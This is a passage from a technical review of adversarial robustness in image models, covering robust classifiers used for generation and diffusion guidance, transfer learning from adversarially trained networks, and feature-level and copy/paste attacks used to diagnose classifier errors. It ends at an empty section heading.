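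| Method | Accuracy | Under attack | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.90% | 4.28% | 38.40 | 8.76 |
| JEM++ | 93.73% | 41.06% | 37.12 | 8.29 |
| Strongest earlier joint model | 96.03% | 29.63% | 17.38 | 8.07 |
| JEAT | 85.16% | 28.43% | 38.24 | 8.80 |
| WEAT, starting images from principal components | 83.36% | 49.02% | 30.74 | 8.97 |
| WEAT, starting images as for the other models | 83.36% | 49.02% | 177.92 | 3.50 |
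| EB-JDAT, built on JEM++ | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 | 7.66 |
| EB-JDAT, built on SADAJEM | 90.39% | 66.30% | 27.42 | 8.05 |

EB-JDAT is by far the most robust method in the table, but it gives up more than five points of accuracy and ten points of FID to the strongest joint model. So it improves the trade-off without removing it. (The paper's introduction claims 68.76% under AutoAttack, but its results list that number under PGD and give 66.12% for AutoAttack, averaged over three runs.)

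The two WEAT rows describe the same network. Changing only how the researchers chose the starting images raised the FID from 30.74 to 177.92. The quality of a classifier's images can therefore depend heavily on the starting images. This is also a reason for caution about Santurkar and colleagues' results, because their starting images already contained the typical colors and layout of the class.

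EB-JDAT was also tested with parts of its training removed. When it was trained only to classify perturbed images, its FID was 173.53. Adding the energy gap between clean and perturbed images lowered the FID to 42.57, and adding JEM's generated images as well lowered it only to 39.67. The perturbed images seem to provide most of the improvement that would otherwise come from JEM's sampler, although training collapsed partway through in the classification-only version, which exaggerates the first drop.

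### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. To get an image of a particular class, one can add a classifier's gradient to every step. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly noisy image at step $t$. In this method, called classifier guidance, the diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, which makes the image more realistic, and the classifier supplies the second, which makes it fit the class. Multiplying the second term by a number $s$ above 1 strengthens the class features but reduces variety.

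A standard classifier can label images well and still guide a diffusion model poorly. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, argue that training for accuracy doesn't determine the classifier's gradients. They cite the result, discussed earlier, that the gradients of a classifier's scores can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss. That result doesn't apply to guidance, which uses the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x_t)$, the loss with its sign reversed. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because a network that fits the labels at a limited number of images can vary in odd ways between them.

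They also worry that a standard classifier's gradient contains patterns that people can't see. Adding these patterns at every step resembles an attack on Inception, the network used to compute FID, so the FID might improve even if the images don't.

Guidance requires a classifier that works on images at every noise level, so Kawar and colleagues trained their own robust classifier on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels instead of using an existing one. For each training image, they added a random amount of noise, ran up to seven PGD steps within an L2 budget of 0.5, and stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image. Stopping early kept the attacks from being too strong for the network at the start of training, when heavy noise already made classification difficult.

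The diffusion model being guided already received the class label as an input. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Standard classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

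The standard classifier, which was also trained on noisy images, accounts for 96% of the total improvement in FID. The robust classifier made the images more realistic and less varied. Stronger guidance has the same effect, so part of the difference may come from the guidance strength chosen for each classifier.

Kawar and colleagues say that readable gradients, unlike standard ones, can't be adversarial to the quality measures. That is hard to reconcile with Santurkar and colleagues, who explained their own high Inception Score by saying that images from a robust classifier also fool Inception. Human judgments are more convincing here. Kawar and colleagues showed people 200 pairs of images, one from each classifier, with the same class and random seed. People had a real but modest preference for the robust classifier's images. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier, 32.4%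 favored the standard one, and the rest reported no difference.

### Stable gradients without adversarial training

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, asked whether a classifier that was not trained on noise can guide a diffusion model. They call a classifier "robust" if it was trained on the diffusion model's noise, with no attacks involved, so even Kawar and colleagues' standard classifier would count as robust.

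One network was trained on clean photographs of faces and another on noisy ones, both to recognize whether the face was labelled female. The clean-trained network's accuracy fell to chance before a quarter of the noise steps had passed, and its gradient changed abruptly from one step to the next. Using this network directly for guidance pushed the diffusion process so far off course that it produced no usable images.

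Two changes fixed this. Instead of the noisy image, the classifier receives the diffusion model's best guess at the finished picture,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise that the model predicts and $\bar\alpha_t$ says how much of the original image is left at step $t$. The method then replaces each gradient $g_t$ with a moving average that gives the newest one a weight of only 1%:

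$$v_t=0.99\,v_{t-1}+0.01\,g_t.$$

(The subscript $t-1$ here means the previous guidance step.) Random changes in the gradient mostly cancel out, and directions that persist build up.

With both changes, the clean-trained network guided the model better than the noise-trained one. The FID against real images of the target class was 13.9, the best of any method tested. The approach also worked with an existing diffusion model for larger images of faces, where this FID fell by 7.52 points. It uses much more memory because the gradient must pass through the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

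Vaeth and colleagues also report that the guiding classifier recognized over 99% of the larger faces as the target class. This is weak evidence about the pictures themselves, since the guidance was designed to raise that same classifier's score. They didn't test an adversarially trained network, so the study can't show that moving averages work as well as one. It does show that much of the problem with standard gradients comes from noise and instability, which can also be reduced without adversarial training.

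### A robust classifier as a corrector

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a robust classifier to correct a flow model's images during generation. A flow model, like a diffusion model, turns noise into an image in small steps, but it follows a learned direction of movement that can also be followed in reverse. The researchers ran a trained flow model backward from real photographs and saved the intermediate states. Running the model forward from any of these states should lead back to a real photograph, apart from numerical error. They then trained the classifier to distinguish these states from those the model produces when it starts from noise. During generation, the classifier's gradient pushes the unfinished image toward the states that lead to real photographs.

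The classifier needed adversarial training for this. Otherwise, its gradients became unstable, and extra correction steps helped only erratically. After adversarial training, five corrections lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.47 and raised the number of network evaluations per image from 40 to 50.

The researchers also tried a score model, which learns the direction toward more probable images and needs no attacks during training. It reached 3.45 with one correction and 3.37 with eleven. The classifier did better when they applied a single correction at any step except the last, but the score model gave the best overall result. They used only the score model for their ImageNet experiments, which required more computation.

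### What robust classifiers still contribute

EB-JDAT's best FID on CIFAR-10 was 27.42, much worse than the uncorrected flow model's 4.34, so a classifier is no longer a serious alternative to a dedicated generator. Guidance can also work without a classifier. Classifier-free guidance combines a diffusion model's predictions with and without the class label, and a single network can make both.

A separate classifier still makes it easier to add a class later, because the diffusion model can stay as it is. Kawar and colleagues also point out that adding the gradients for several classes can guide one image toward all of them. These are advantages of classifier guidance in general. The evidence for making the classifier robust comes from the small gains in their experiment and from the flow model's corrector, where another method did slightly better.

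Robust classifiers may be more useful for editing, where a photograph already supplies most of the picture. *MAGIC* (2022) synthesizes images that follow a mask, using a "quasi-robust" classifier trained with a small perturbation budget. The small budget keeps the classifier accurate, so one network can both classify and edit. Other researchers have inverted robust representations to remove noise, transfer artistic style and detect anomalies.

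Generated images can also expose what a classifier has learned. Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse-and-zebra classifier against L-infinity attacks and tried to use it to turn zebras into horses. This failed, apparently because the network associated horses with blue sky. The failed images revealed a shortcut that the classifier's accuracy on similar photographs would not have shown.

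## Do robust models make better starting points for new tasks?

People who have only a few thousand labelled pictures usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet. In *fixed-feature transfer*, they keep the network's weights fixed and train only a new final layer, which maps the network's representation to the new labels. In *full fine-tuning*, they train every weight. Full fine-tuning takes more compute and usually gives higher accuracy, but fixed-feature transfer tests the representation more directly.

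Starting from a robust network might make the new classifier more accurate on ordinary images or harder to fool. The evidence for these two benefits comes from different experiments, though people often treat them as one claim.

### Accuracy on twelve other datasets

Researchers had good reason to expect robust networks to transfer badly. Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, and Kornblith, Shlens and Le had found in 2019 that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally do better on new tasks. But robust networks also have representations that are easier for people to interpret, and those representations might be more useful on new tasks.

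Salman, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), using ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50. They trained each architecture on ImageNet both normally and adversarially, with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5, then transferred the networks to 12 datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. The table compares the best standard network with the best robust one, averaged over ten runs. The researchers chose the architecture and budget using separate runs, so chance variation in the selection runs did not inflate the robust networks' scores.

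| Dataset | Fixed-feature, standard | Fixed-feature, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Birdsnap | 48.40% | 50.75% | 75.90% | 76.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01% | 92.54% | 94.85% | 95.67% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87% | 85.16% | 86.54% | 87.92% |
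| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% | 76.11% | 77.05% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% | 97.13% | 96.94% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% | 88.61% | 89.10% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02% | 58.80% | 63.90% | 64.97% |

The average gain was 5.2 points for fixed-feature transfer and 0.8 points for full fine-tuning. More than half of the fixed-feature gain came from the two CIFAR datasets. The best robust networks were also better starting points than the standard one for systems that locate and outline objects in photographs.

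A network that is less accurate on its original task can transfer much better to a new one. A robust ResNet-50, trained with a budget of 3, classified 62.83% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 75.80% for the standard version. With a new final layer, the robust network reached 94.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the standard network reached 79.61%.

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020). According to Salman and colleagues, they also examined how the benefit depends on training length and on the size of the new dataset, which matters most to people with few labels. In an earlier study, Shafahi and colleagues (2019) found that standard networks gave higher accuracy on the new task, but they were trying to keep the new classifier robust rather than find the perturbation budget that made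 it most accurate.

Salman and colleagues used only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's labels, so their results don't show whether the accuracy benefit extends to self-supervised networks or to models trained on captioned images.

### How much of the gain comes from robustness?

The standard and robust networks compared in the table can have different architectures, which affects the result. For ResNet-50 alone, robust training at the best budget improved fixed-feature accuracy by less than one point on six of the twelve datasets, including food, pets and flowers. Much of the remaining advantage comes from the network four times as wide. Training that network with a budget of 0.01 raised its CIFAR-100 accuracy from 57.68% to 72.88%, an oddly large jump given that the same budget raised ResNet-50's only from 57.94% to 60.06%.

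A change of length 0.01, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, moves each color value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Resistance to changes that small seems unlikely to explain a 15-point difference. Something other than robustness may have held back the widest standard network, but the cause is unclear because Salman and colleagues report using the same training procedure for every network. Their finding that only robust networks keep improving with width depends partly on the widest standard network's result.

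ResNet-50's fixed-feature accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the perturbation budget used in training, from 82.12% at a budget of 0.01 to 85.35% at 0.1, 91.10% at 0.5 and 94.77% at 3. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks showed similar gains.

### Accuracy and robustness as separate influences

Salman and colleagues explain their results by proposing that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each improve transfer when the other is held fixed. Adversarial training raises robustness but lowers accuracy, so its net effect depends on which change matters more for the new task.

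To test the effect of accuracy, they trained six other architectures with the same budget of 3. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 41.03% to 66.12% and accounted for 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 79% for standard versions of the same architectures. The fit was closer for robust networks on only three of the seven datasets they report, but more accurate robust networks still tended to transfer better, as the explanation predicts.

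The effect of robustness is harder to isolate, because changing the budget also changes accuracy. One rough comparison is between the widest network trained with a budget of 1 and the standard ResNet-50, which have nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (75.51% and 75.80%). In fixed-feature transfer, the robust network did better on eight datasets and worse on birds, textures, flowers and pets. It was also four times as wide, so robustness was not the only difference. These mixed results suggest that the value of robustness depends on the task, even when accuracy is similar.

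### Why the best budget depends on the dataset

The most effective budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suggest that the best budget depends on how fine the distinctions between classes are. They imagine a dataset whose two classes differ only in one pixel, by an amount $\delta$. A standard network could separate them however small $\delta$ was. A network trained to ignore changes of length $\varepsilon$ would struggle if $\delta<\varepsilon$, because it was trained to ignore differences that small.

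Image size matters for the same reason. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to fit a network built for ImageNet. Enlarging a picture eightfold in each direction turns every pixel into 64, which makes the L2 distance between two pictures about eight times as large. A budget of 3 is therefore much less restrictive for enlarged CIFAR pictures than for detailed photographs.

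To test this, the researchers shrank the images in all 12 datasets to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again. Robust networks then did much better than standard ones on almost every dataset. With ResNet-50 as a fixed feature extractor, accuracy on pets was 53.98% for the standard network and 70.16% for the robust network trained with a perturbation budget of 1. On the original pet photographs, the standard network was ahead, 90.92% to 87.84%. On the shrunken Caltech-101 images, training with a budget of 3 raised accuracy from 56.55% to 78.86%.

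The experiment also suggests another reason for the large CIFAR gains. Shrinking a picture destroys fine detail, and standard networks depend heavily on fine patterns, many of them non-robust features. A robust network relies on these patterns less, so losing them affects it less. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that resolution is only a rough proxy for how fine the class distinctions are. The result favors a robust network when the new pictures are small or blurred, and a standard or very mildly robust one when the classes differ in small details.

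### Small perturbations as a regularizer

Adversarial training with a very small budget can also act as a regularizer, a constraint that helps a network perform better on data it has not seen. AdvProp, a 2019 method for image classifiers, used adversarial examples to raise ordinary accuracy and kept separate normalization statistics for them because their activations are distributed differently. FreeLB and SMART, from the same year, applied the idea to language models by perturbing the vectors that represent words. Plain adversarial training has a weaker effect. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, a network twice as wide as ResNet-50 reached 76.97% accuracy on ImageNet with standard training and 77.26% with a budget of 0.03, a difference small enough to be chance. With a budget of 3, accuracy fell to 66.90%.

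### Does the new classifier inherit the robustness?

There is a simple reason to expect inheritance when only the final layer changes. If a class score is $w^\top R(x)$, where $R(x)$ is the representation and $w$ holds the new weights, a perturbation $\delta$ can change the score by at most

$$|w^\top R(x+\delta)-w^\top R(x)|\le\|w\|_2\,\|R(x+\delta)-R(x)\|_2.$$

If no allowed perturbation moves the representation far, an attacker can't change the score much unless the new weights are large. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a related bound for contrastive learning. It also cites earlier experiments in which a robust contrastive network, after its last layer was retrained on unmodified images, stayed much more robust than a network trained from scratch. Full fine-tuning removes this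 protection because it can change $R$.

*Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Yamada and Otani, 2022) compared the two kinds of transfer, mostly for robustness to noise, blur and bad weather rather than to attacks. The tasks were object detection and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. When the pretrained weights were frozen, noise reduced a standard ResNet-50's segmentation score by 49.0%. Two ResNet-50s whose ImageNet training included artificially corrupted pictures lost 17.8% and 20.1%. A Swin vision transformer without such training lost 13.6%, so architecture mattered at least as much as robust training.

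After full fine-tuning, the transformer lost the smallest share of its performance on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-50 lost less than the two trained on corrupted images, which suggests that fine-tuning removed their advantage. In another test, lower learning rates preserved more of the robustness but reduced performance on clean images.

Yamada and Otani also fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50s, with budgets of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. They conclude that adversarial training doesn't help robustness carry over, but their results are mixed. The network with the smallest budget lost the least accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures. After fine-tuning for detection and segmentation, however, it lost the largest share of its performance, so by that measure the networks with larger budgets were more robust.

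Those networks also did worse on clean pictures, which complicates the comparison. Suppose one network scores 40 on clean pictures and 30 on corrupted ones, while another scores 36 and 28. The second loses a smaller share of its score on corrupted pictures, 22% instead of 25%, but is worse on both kinds. The experiment shows only that robustness on ImageNet is a poor guide to robustness after fine-tuning, not that adversarial training doesn't help.

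### Attacks on self-supervised networks after transfer

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, directly tested how well seven self-supervised ResNet-50s and a supervised one resisted adversarial attacks. All eight were trained without attacks. The table shows the results for the supervised network and for MoCoV3, the self-supervised network that resisted attacks best on ImageNet. For each new task, only the task's own layers were trained, and the weights below them stayed frozen.

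| Task | MoCoV3, unmodified | MoCoV3, under attack | Supervised, unmodified | Supervised, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.6 | 40.5 | 76.1 | 34.5 |
| Other classification datasets | 80.5 | 40.3 | 74.6 | 31.2 |
| Segmentation | 76.2 | 19.9 | 74.2 | 16.5 |
| Detecting people | 87.3 | 18.5 | 86.1 | 18.0 |

MoCoV3's advantage carried over to other classification datasets but largely disappeared in detection, where all eight networks lost at least three quarters of their score. Çağatan and colleagues suspect that the attacks mainly exploit the layers added for the new task, in which case a robust representation beneath them offers little protection.

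They also asked whether the drop under attack on ImageNet predicts the drop on a new classification task. For attacks tailored to each image, the correlation was 0.88 when they retrained only the final layer and 0.36 after full fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, where one fixed change fools the network on many images, it stayed above 0.9 in both settings. These figures are rough because they come from only eight networks, but they fit the expectation that fine-tuning can change which networks are easiest to fool.

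The attack scores should also be read with caution. The supervised network kept 34.5% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, whereas strong attacks at the usual budgets bring standard networks close to zero. The scores are averages over several attacks, some of which must have been weak, and a small lead measured with weak attacks could vanish under stronger ones.

### One round of adversarial training for many tasks

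Repeating adversarial training for every new task takes a lot of computation. If a model stayed robust on later tasks after being adversarially trained once, it would avoid most of that computation.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that this is possible in an idealized setting. The model adapts by in-context learning: it receives labelled examples of a new task as part of its input, and its weights don't change. Each example has the form

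$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma),$$

where $y$ is a label of $+1$ or $-1$ and $U$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) that differs from task to task. The mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ are the same for all tasks. The labelled examples are clean, and the attacker perturbs only the input that the model has to classify.

Before the rotation, the best linear rule under attack has weights

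$$w=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Adding $\tau$ to every variance reduces the weight on precise but fragile coordinates. In the two-coordinate example used earlier, with a budget of 0.4, $\tau$ is a little over 0.5, and the formula reproduces the weights that were most accurate under attack, up to rounding.

A linear transformer, whose attention has no softmax, can build this rule from the labelled examples. Each layer multiplies by an estimate of the examples' covariance, so several layers can combine $\mu$, $\Sigma\mu$, $\Sigma^2\mu$ and so on into the weights the task requires. Kumano assumes that the transformer has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the directions that carry information about the label. Kumano also assumes that the attack is too small to cancel the difference between the classes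 completely, and that training finds the transformer weights with the lowest loss.

Under these conditions, adversarial training on $T$ tasks gives a model whose error on a new task, with $N$ labelled examples, exceeds the lowest possible error under attack by an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N.$$

Standard training can't achieve this even with unlimited data, unless all the informative directions have the same variance. In that case, the best rules with and without an attacker point in the same direction.

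Kumano proves that here too, adversarial training can lower accuracy on unmodified inputs, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Robust prediction also requires more labelled examples in the prompt. To come within the same fixed distance of the lowest possible error, standard prediction needs one example, while robust prediction in $d$ dimensions needs a number proportional to $\sqrt d$.

Kumano then trained more realistic transformers, with six layers and ordinary softmax attention, to separate pairs of image classes, and tested them on classes that were not in the training data.

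| Dataset | Training | Unmodified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The model remained robust on new classes, but its accuracy on unmodified images fell by 10.4 and 3.4 points. Salman and colleagues found that this accuracy rose, but they could choose the best budget for each dataset, whereas Kumano's model had to use the same weights for every task. The new tasks in the theory are also rotated versions of a single problem, so they are far more alike than the tasks people usually want to transfer between. Kumano acknowledges this limit and adds that nobody yet knows how useful the approach would be at the scale of today's large pretrained models.

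## How can visible, meaningful attacks reveal what a vision model gets wrong?

Running PGD on an image classifier usually shows that the classifier has a weakness but not what the weakness is, because the perturbation looks like faint noise. Ilyas and colleagues showed that such noise often contains patterns that predict the class, but a person can't name those patterns, guess which other photographs contain them, or work out what training data would stop the network from relying on them.

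An error is easier to act on when its cause is visible. If a network mistakes a bee for a fly when a traffic light is in the picture, anyone can describe that fault in a sentence, predict where it will happen again and check the prediction with new photographs.

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, took their inspiration from the ringlet butterfly, whose wings have eyespots that stun predators. The spots work on different predators and against different backgrounds, and they are easy to describe. The researchers looked for changes with the same qualities that would fool a classifier. Such a change is a feature-level attack, which adds or alters something visible. It has no budget for pixel values, but the attacker may change only a small part of the picture. ("Robust" in the paper's title means that the attack keeps working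 on new images, and has nothing to do with robust models.)

### Searching inside an image generator

The attack adjusts the hidden activations of BigGAN instead of adjusting pixels directly. BigGAN has learned to turn activations into pictures of objects, so changing them tends to produce shapes and textures instead of noise. The most successful version makes a square patch that covers one sixteenth of the image:

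1. Generate a patch from the current activations.
2. Distort it at random, for example by blurring or rotating it, and paste it at a random position in a randomly chosen photograph.
3. Run the classifier under attack, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and compute its loss for the wrong class that the attacker wants, called the target class.
4. Follow the gradient back through the classifier and the generator, and change the activations to lower that loss.
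5. Repeat with new photographs, positions and distortions.

If $\delta$ is the change to the activations, the search minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big],$$

where $A$ produces the patched image from photograph $x$, distortion $t$ and location $l$, $C$ is the classifier, and $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is its loss for the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$. The average prevents the patch from relying on a quirk of one photograph, because the next step will use a different one.

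The second part of the loss controls what the patch looks like. In its full form, for an attacked image $a$ containing a patch $p$, it is

$$\lambda_1\,TV(a)+\lambda_2\,F(p)+\lambda_3\,H(p)-\lambda_4\,T(p),$$

where the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term.

The total variation, $TV$, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. It is 3 for a row of values 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 for 0, 0, 1, 1, so the penalty discourages fine-grained patterns. The other terms apply to the patch alone, cut out and enlarged. $F$ is low when BigGAN's discriminator, the network it learned to fool, classifies the patch as real. $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier $C'$, which is low when $C'$ is confident about what the patch shows. $T$ is the loss of $C'$ for the target class, and subtracting it rewards a patch that $C'$ does not classify as the target class.

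Together, these three terms "disguise" the patch as something else. The disguise is meant to help people learn which unrelated objects can cause a mistake, since they would learn nothing surprising about why a network answered "fly" from a patch that simply showed a fly. For $C'$, Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained ResNet-50s, which made the patches easier to interpret. The readable representations of robust models therefore helped diagnose a standard model.

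The researchers also altered a region of BigGAN's hidden layer while the model generated a whole picture. The altered part of that picture can then serve as a patch of any shape on photographs.

### How well the patches fool a classifier

Casper and colleagues compared their full method with six versions that each left out some of its parts. For each version, they generated patches for random target classes until they had 250 that the network did not classify as the target class when given the patch alone. The version that optimized pixels directly, without the generator or the disguise terms, was the least effective at fooling the network.

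The baseline attack pasted resized photographs of the target class into other images. The model's average confidence in the target class was only 0.0024, so a small picture of the target is not enough to change the label of an arbitrary photograph.

The patches also worked when printed. The researchers generated 100 disguised patches, printed the ten that worked best and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a backpack. The network's average confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half the digital result for the same patches, though it varied widely (standard deviation 0.318). Printing and photographing a patch changes its pixel values, so the successful patches can't have depended on their exact values alone.

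Patches optimized against a group of other networks sometimes fooled the ResNet-50 too. Many failed, but a sizable fraction made its average confidence in the target class exceed 0.1. Requiring attacks to meet several goals at once, such as being disguised and working on any photograph, made them weaker and slower to produce, and the researchers had to screen more of them to find good ones.

Some patches suggested associations the network had learned. Patches for "barbershop" contained barber-pole stripes, a sensible cue. Patches for "bikini" contained a particular type of skin, an association that Casper and colleagues describe as a socially harmful bias.

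### From a suspicious patch to a copy/paste test

A person interpreting an optimized patch may see colored circles and miss a texture that the network is reacting to. A copy/paste attack tests the interpretation by inserting part of one natural image into another. The inserted object was not optimized against the network, so if it causes the predicted error, the interpretation has identified something the network responds to.

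Casper and colleagues credit the approach to earlier work on interpretability. In 2019, Carter and colleagues built activation atlases by collecting images of visual features, and compared the features that the network assigned to the source class with those it assigned to the target class. In 2020, Mu and Andreas matched individual neurons to concepts that people can name and examined the weights connecting each neuron to the classes. Their method can expose an undesirable association, but it can't be used to search for a way to make the network mistake one chosen class for another.

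Feature-level attacks allow that kind of search. In the example of the bee and the fly, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They chose "bee" as the source class and "fly" as the target, and generated patches that turned bee photographs into flies. They left out the disguise terms.
2. They looked for recurring shapes in the patches and found colored circles.
3. They formed a hypothesis: the network treats a bee with colorful balls as a fly.
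4. They chose a natural object with colored circles, a traffic light, and pasted a photograph of it into a picture of a bee.
5. They ran the network again. It had labelled the original picture "bee" with 55% confidence, and it labelled the new one "fly" with 97% confidence.

The association depends on the rest of the picture. Patches that made the network mistake traffic lights for flies looked different from those that made it mistake bees for flies, because a traffic light already has colored circles. Casper and colleagues also used feature visualization to produce images typical of "bee" and "fly", but found little in them to suggest a traffic light. In another case, their attack suggested that a blue object would make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one, but the visualizations showed no sign of this. Images typical of a whole class may be a poor guide to such mistakes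 when the source and target classes share most of their features.

The evidence for the method is limited to a few hand-made cases. The researchers allowed themselves up to ten natural patches per attack and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the inserted object most raised the model's confidence in the target. These examples show that such mistakes exist, but not how common they are. Even in the traffic light example, the cause is partly unclear, because a traffic light has a dark case as well as bright colors and round lamps. Pasting in objects with only one of these properties would help narrow down the cause.

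### Automating the search with SNAFUE

Hand-made tests also depend on someone noticing the right shape and thinking of the right object. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated these steps with SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. It compares images by their representations in the network under attack, here an ImageNet ResNet-18:

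1. Make 30 synthetic feature-level patches that turn the source class into the target class, and keep the best ten.
2. Run these ten patches and roughly a quarter of a million natural images through the network, and save the activations from its last hidden layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each natural image's activations and those of each synthetic patch.
4. Take the 300 natural images that most resemble any synthetic patch. Leave out any for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely labels.
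5. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target's confidence most.
6. Have a person look at the ten images and describe what they have in common.

Before step 3, the method gives less weight to activations that vary a lot among the synthetic patches. If an activation averages 2 across the ten patches with a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight is $1-0.5/2=0.75$. If the standard deviation is larger than the average, the weight is zero. The patches presumably fool the network through the features they share, so the weighting focuses the search on those features.

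By comparing representations, SNAFUE needs only 15,000 trials for each pair of classes, while pasting every candidate into 50 photographs would take more than 12 million. The network also has to process the natural images only once, however many pairs of classes the researchers examine.

In their first test, Casper and colleagues tried to reproduce all nine successful copy/paste attacks they knew of on ImageNet networks, three from each of three earlier studies. SNAFUE found ten natural patches for each attack, including successful ones every time. Most searches found features similar to those people had found by hand, and some found new ones.

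The researchers then ran two larger searches. In one, they paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused it with. In the other, they tried to turn ten kinds of clothing into ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and street signs. They chose these classes because clothing often appears with people, and a driving system that fails to detect a pedestrian could cause a serious accident.

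| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches selected | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Pairs with a patch that fooled the network on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The success rate is the share of patched photographs that the network assigns to the target class, minus the share it assigns to that class without a patch. For dissimilar classes, the synthetic patches usually reached a 50% success rate, but only one in 1,000 natural patches did. Either SNAFUE missed the right natural images or few such images exist. The synthetic patches may also have worked partly through patterns that natural objects lack, which would make them a poor guide to real failures between these classes.

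The criterion in the last row is very easy to meet, because each pair had ten patches and 50 photographs. The success rates are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers selected and scored the patches on the same photographs, since ImageNet's validation set has only 50 per class.

In a control experiment with similar classes, patches cut from the center of photographs of the target class reached a 50% success rate in 10.4% of cases, after the same amount of screening. SNAFUE's patches did so in 6.9% of cases, but they were supposed to work without showing the target.

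They did not always meet that condition. One search made the model mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants, which the filter in step 4 should have removed. Other searches returned ten images with nothing obvious in common, or with too much in common. In a search that turned one brown dog breed into another, several of the patches shared brown animals, eyes, noses and green grass, so a person looking at them couldn't tell which of these mattered. SNAFUE also can't find a feature that is missing from its collection of natural images.

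Many of the results were easy to describe, and Casper and colleagues divide them into two types of fault. In the first, cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, and young children made it mistake tandem bicycles for tricycles. The researchers attribute these errors to biases in the training data, where cats presumably often sit in boxes. In the second, the network seemed to represent two unrelated things, such as black-and-white birds and killer whales, in the same way. More varied photographs might correct the first type, but it is less clear what data would correct the second.

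The researchers also tried to automate the final description, using the captioning model BLIP and the 2022 version of ChatGPT. This worked for the cats and the children. For the black-and-white birds, the summary mentioned only "birds", omitting the coloring that probably caused the error. A stronger test of such descriptions would use a fault planted on purpose, because the right answer would be known.

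### Changing the scene with text

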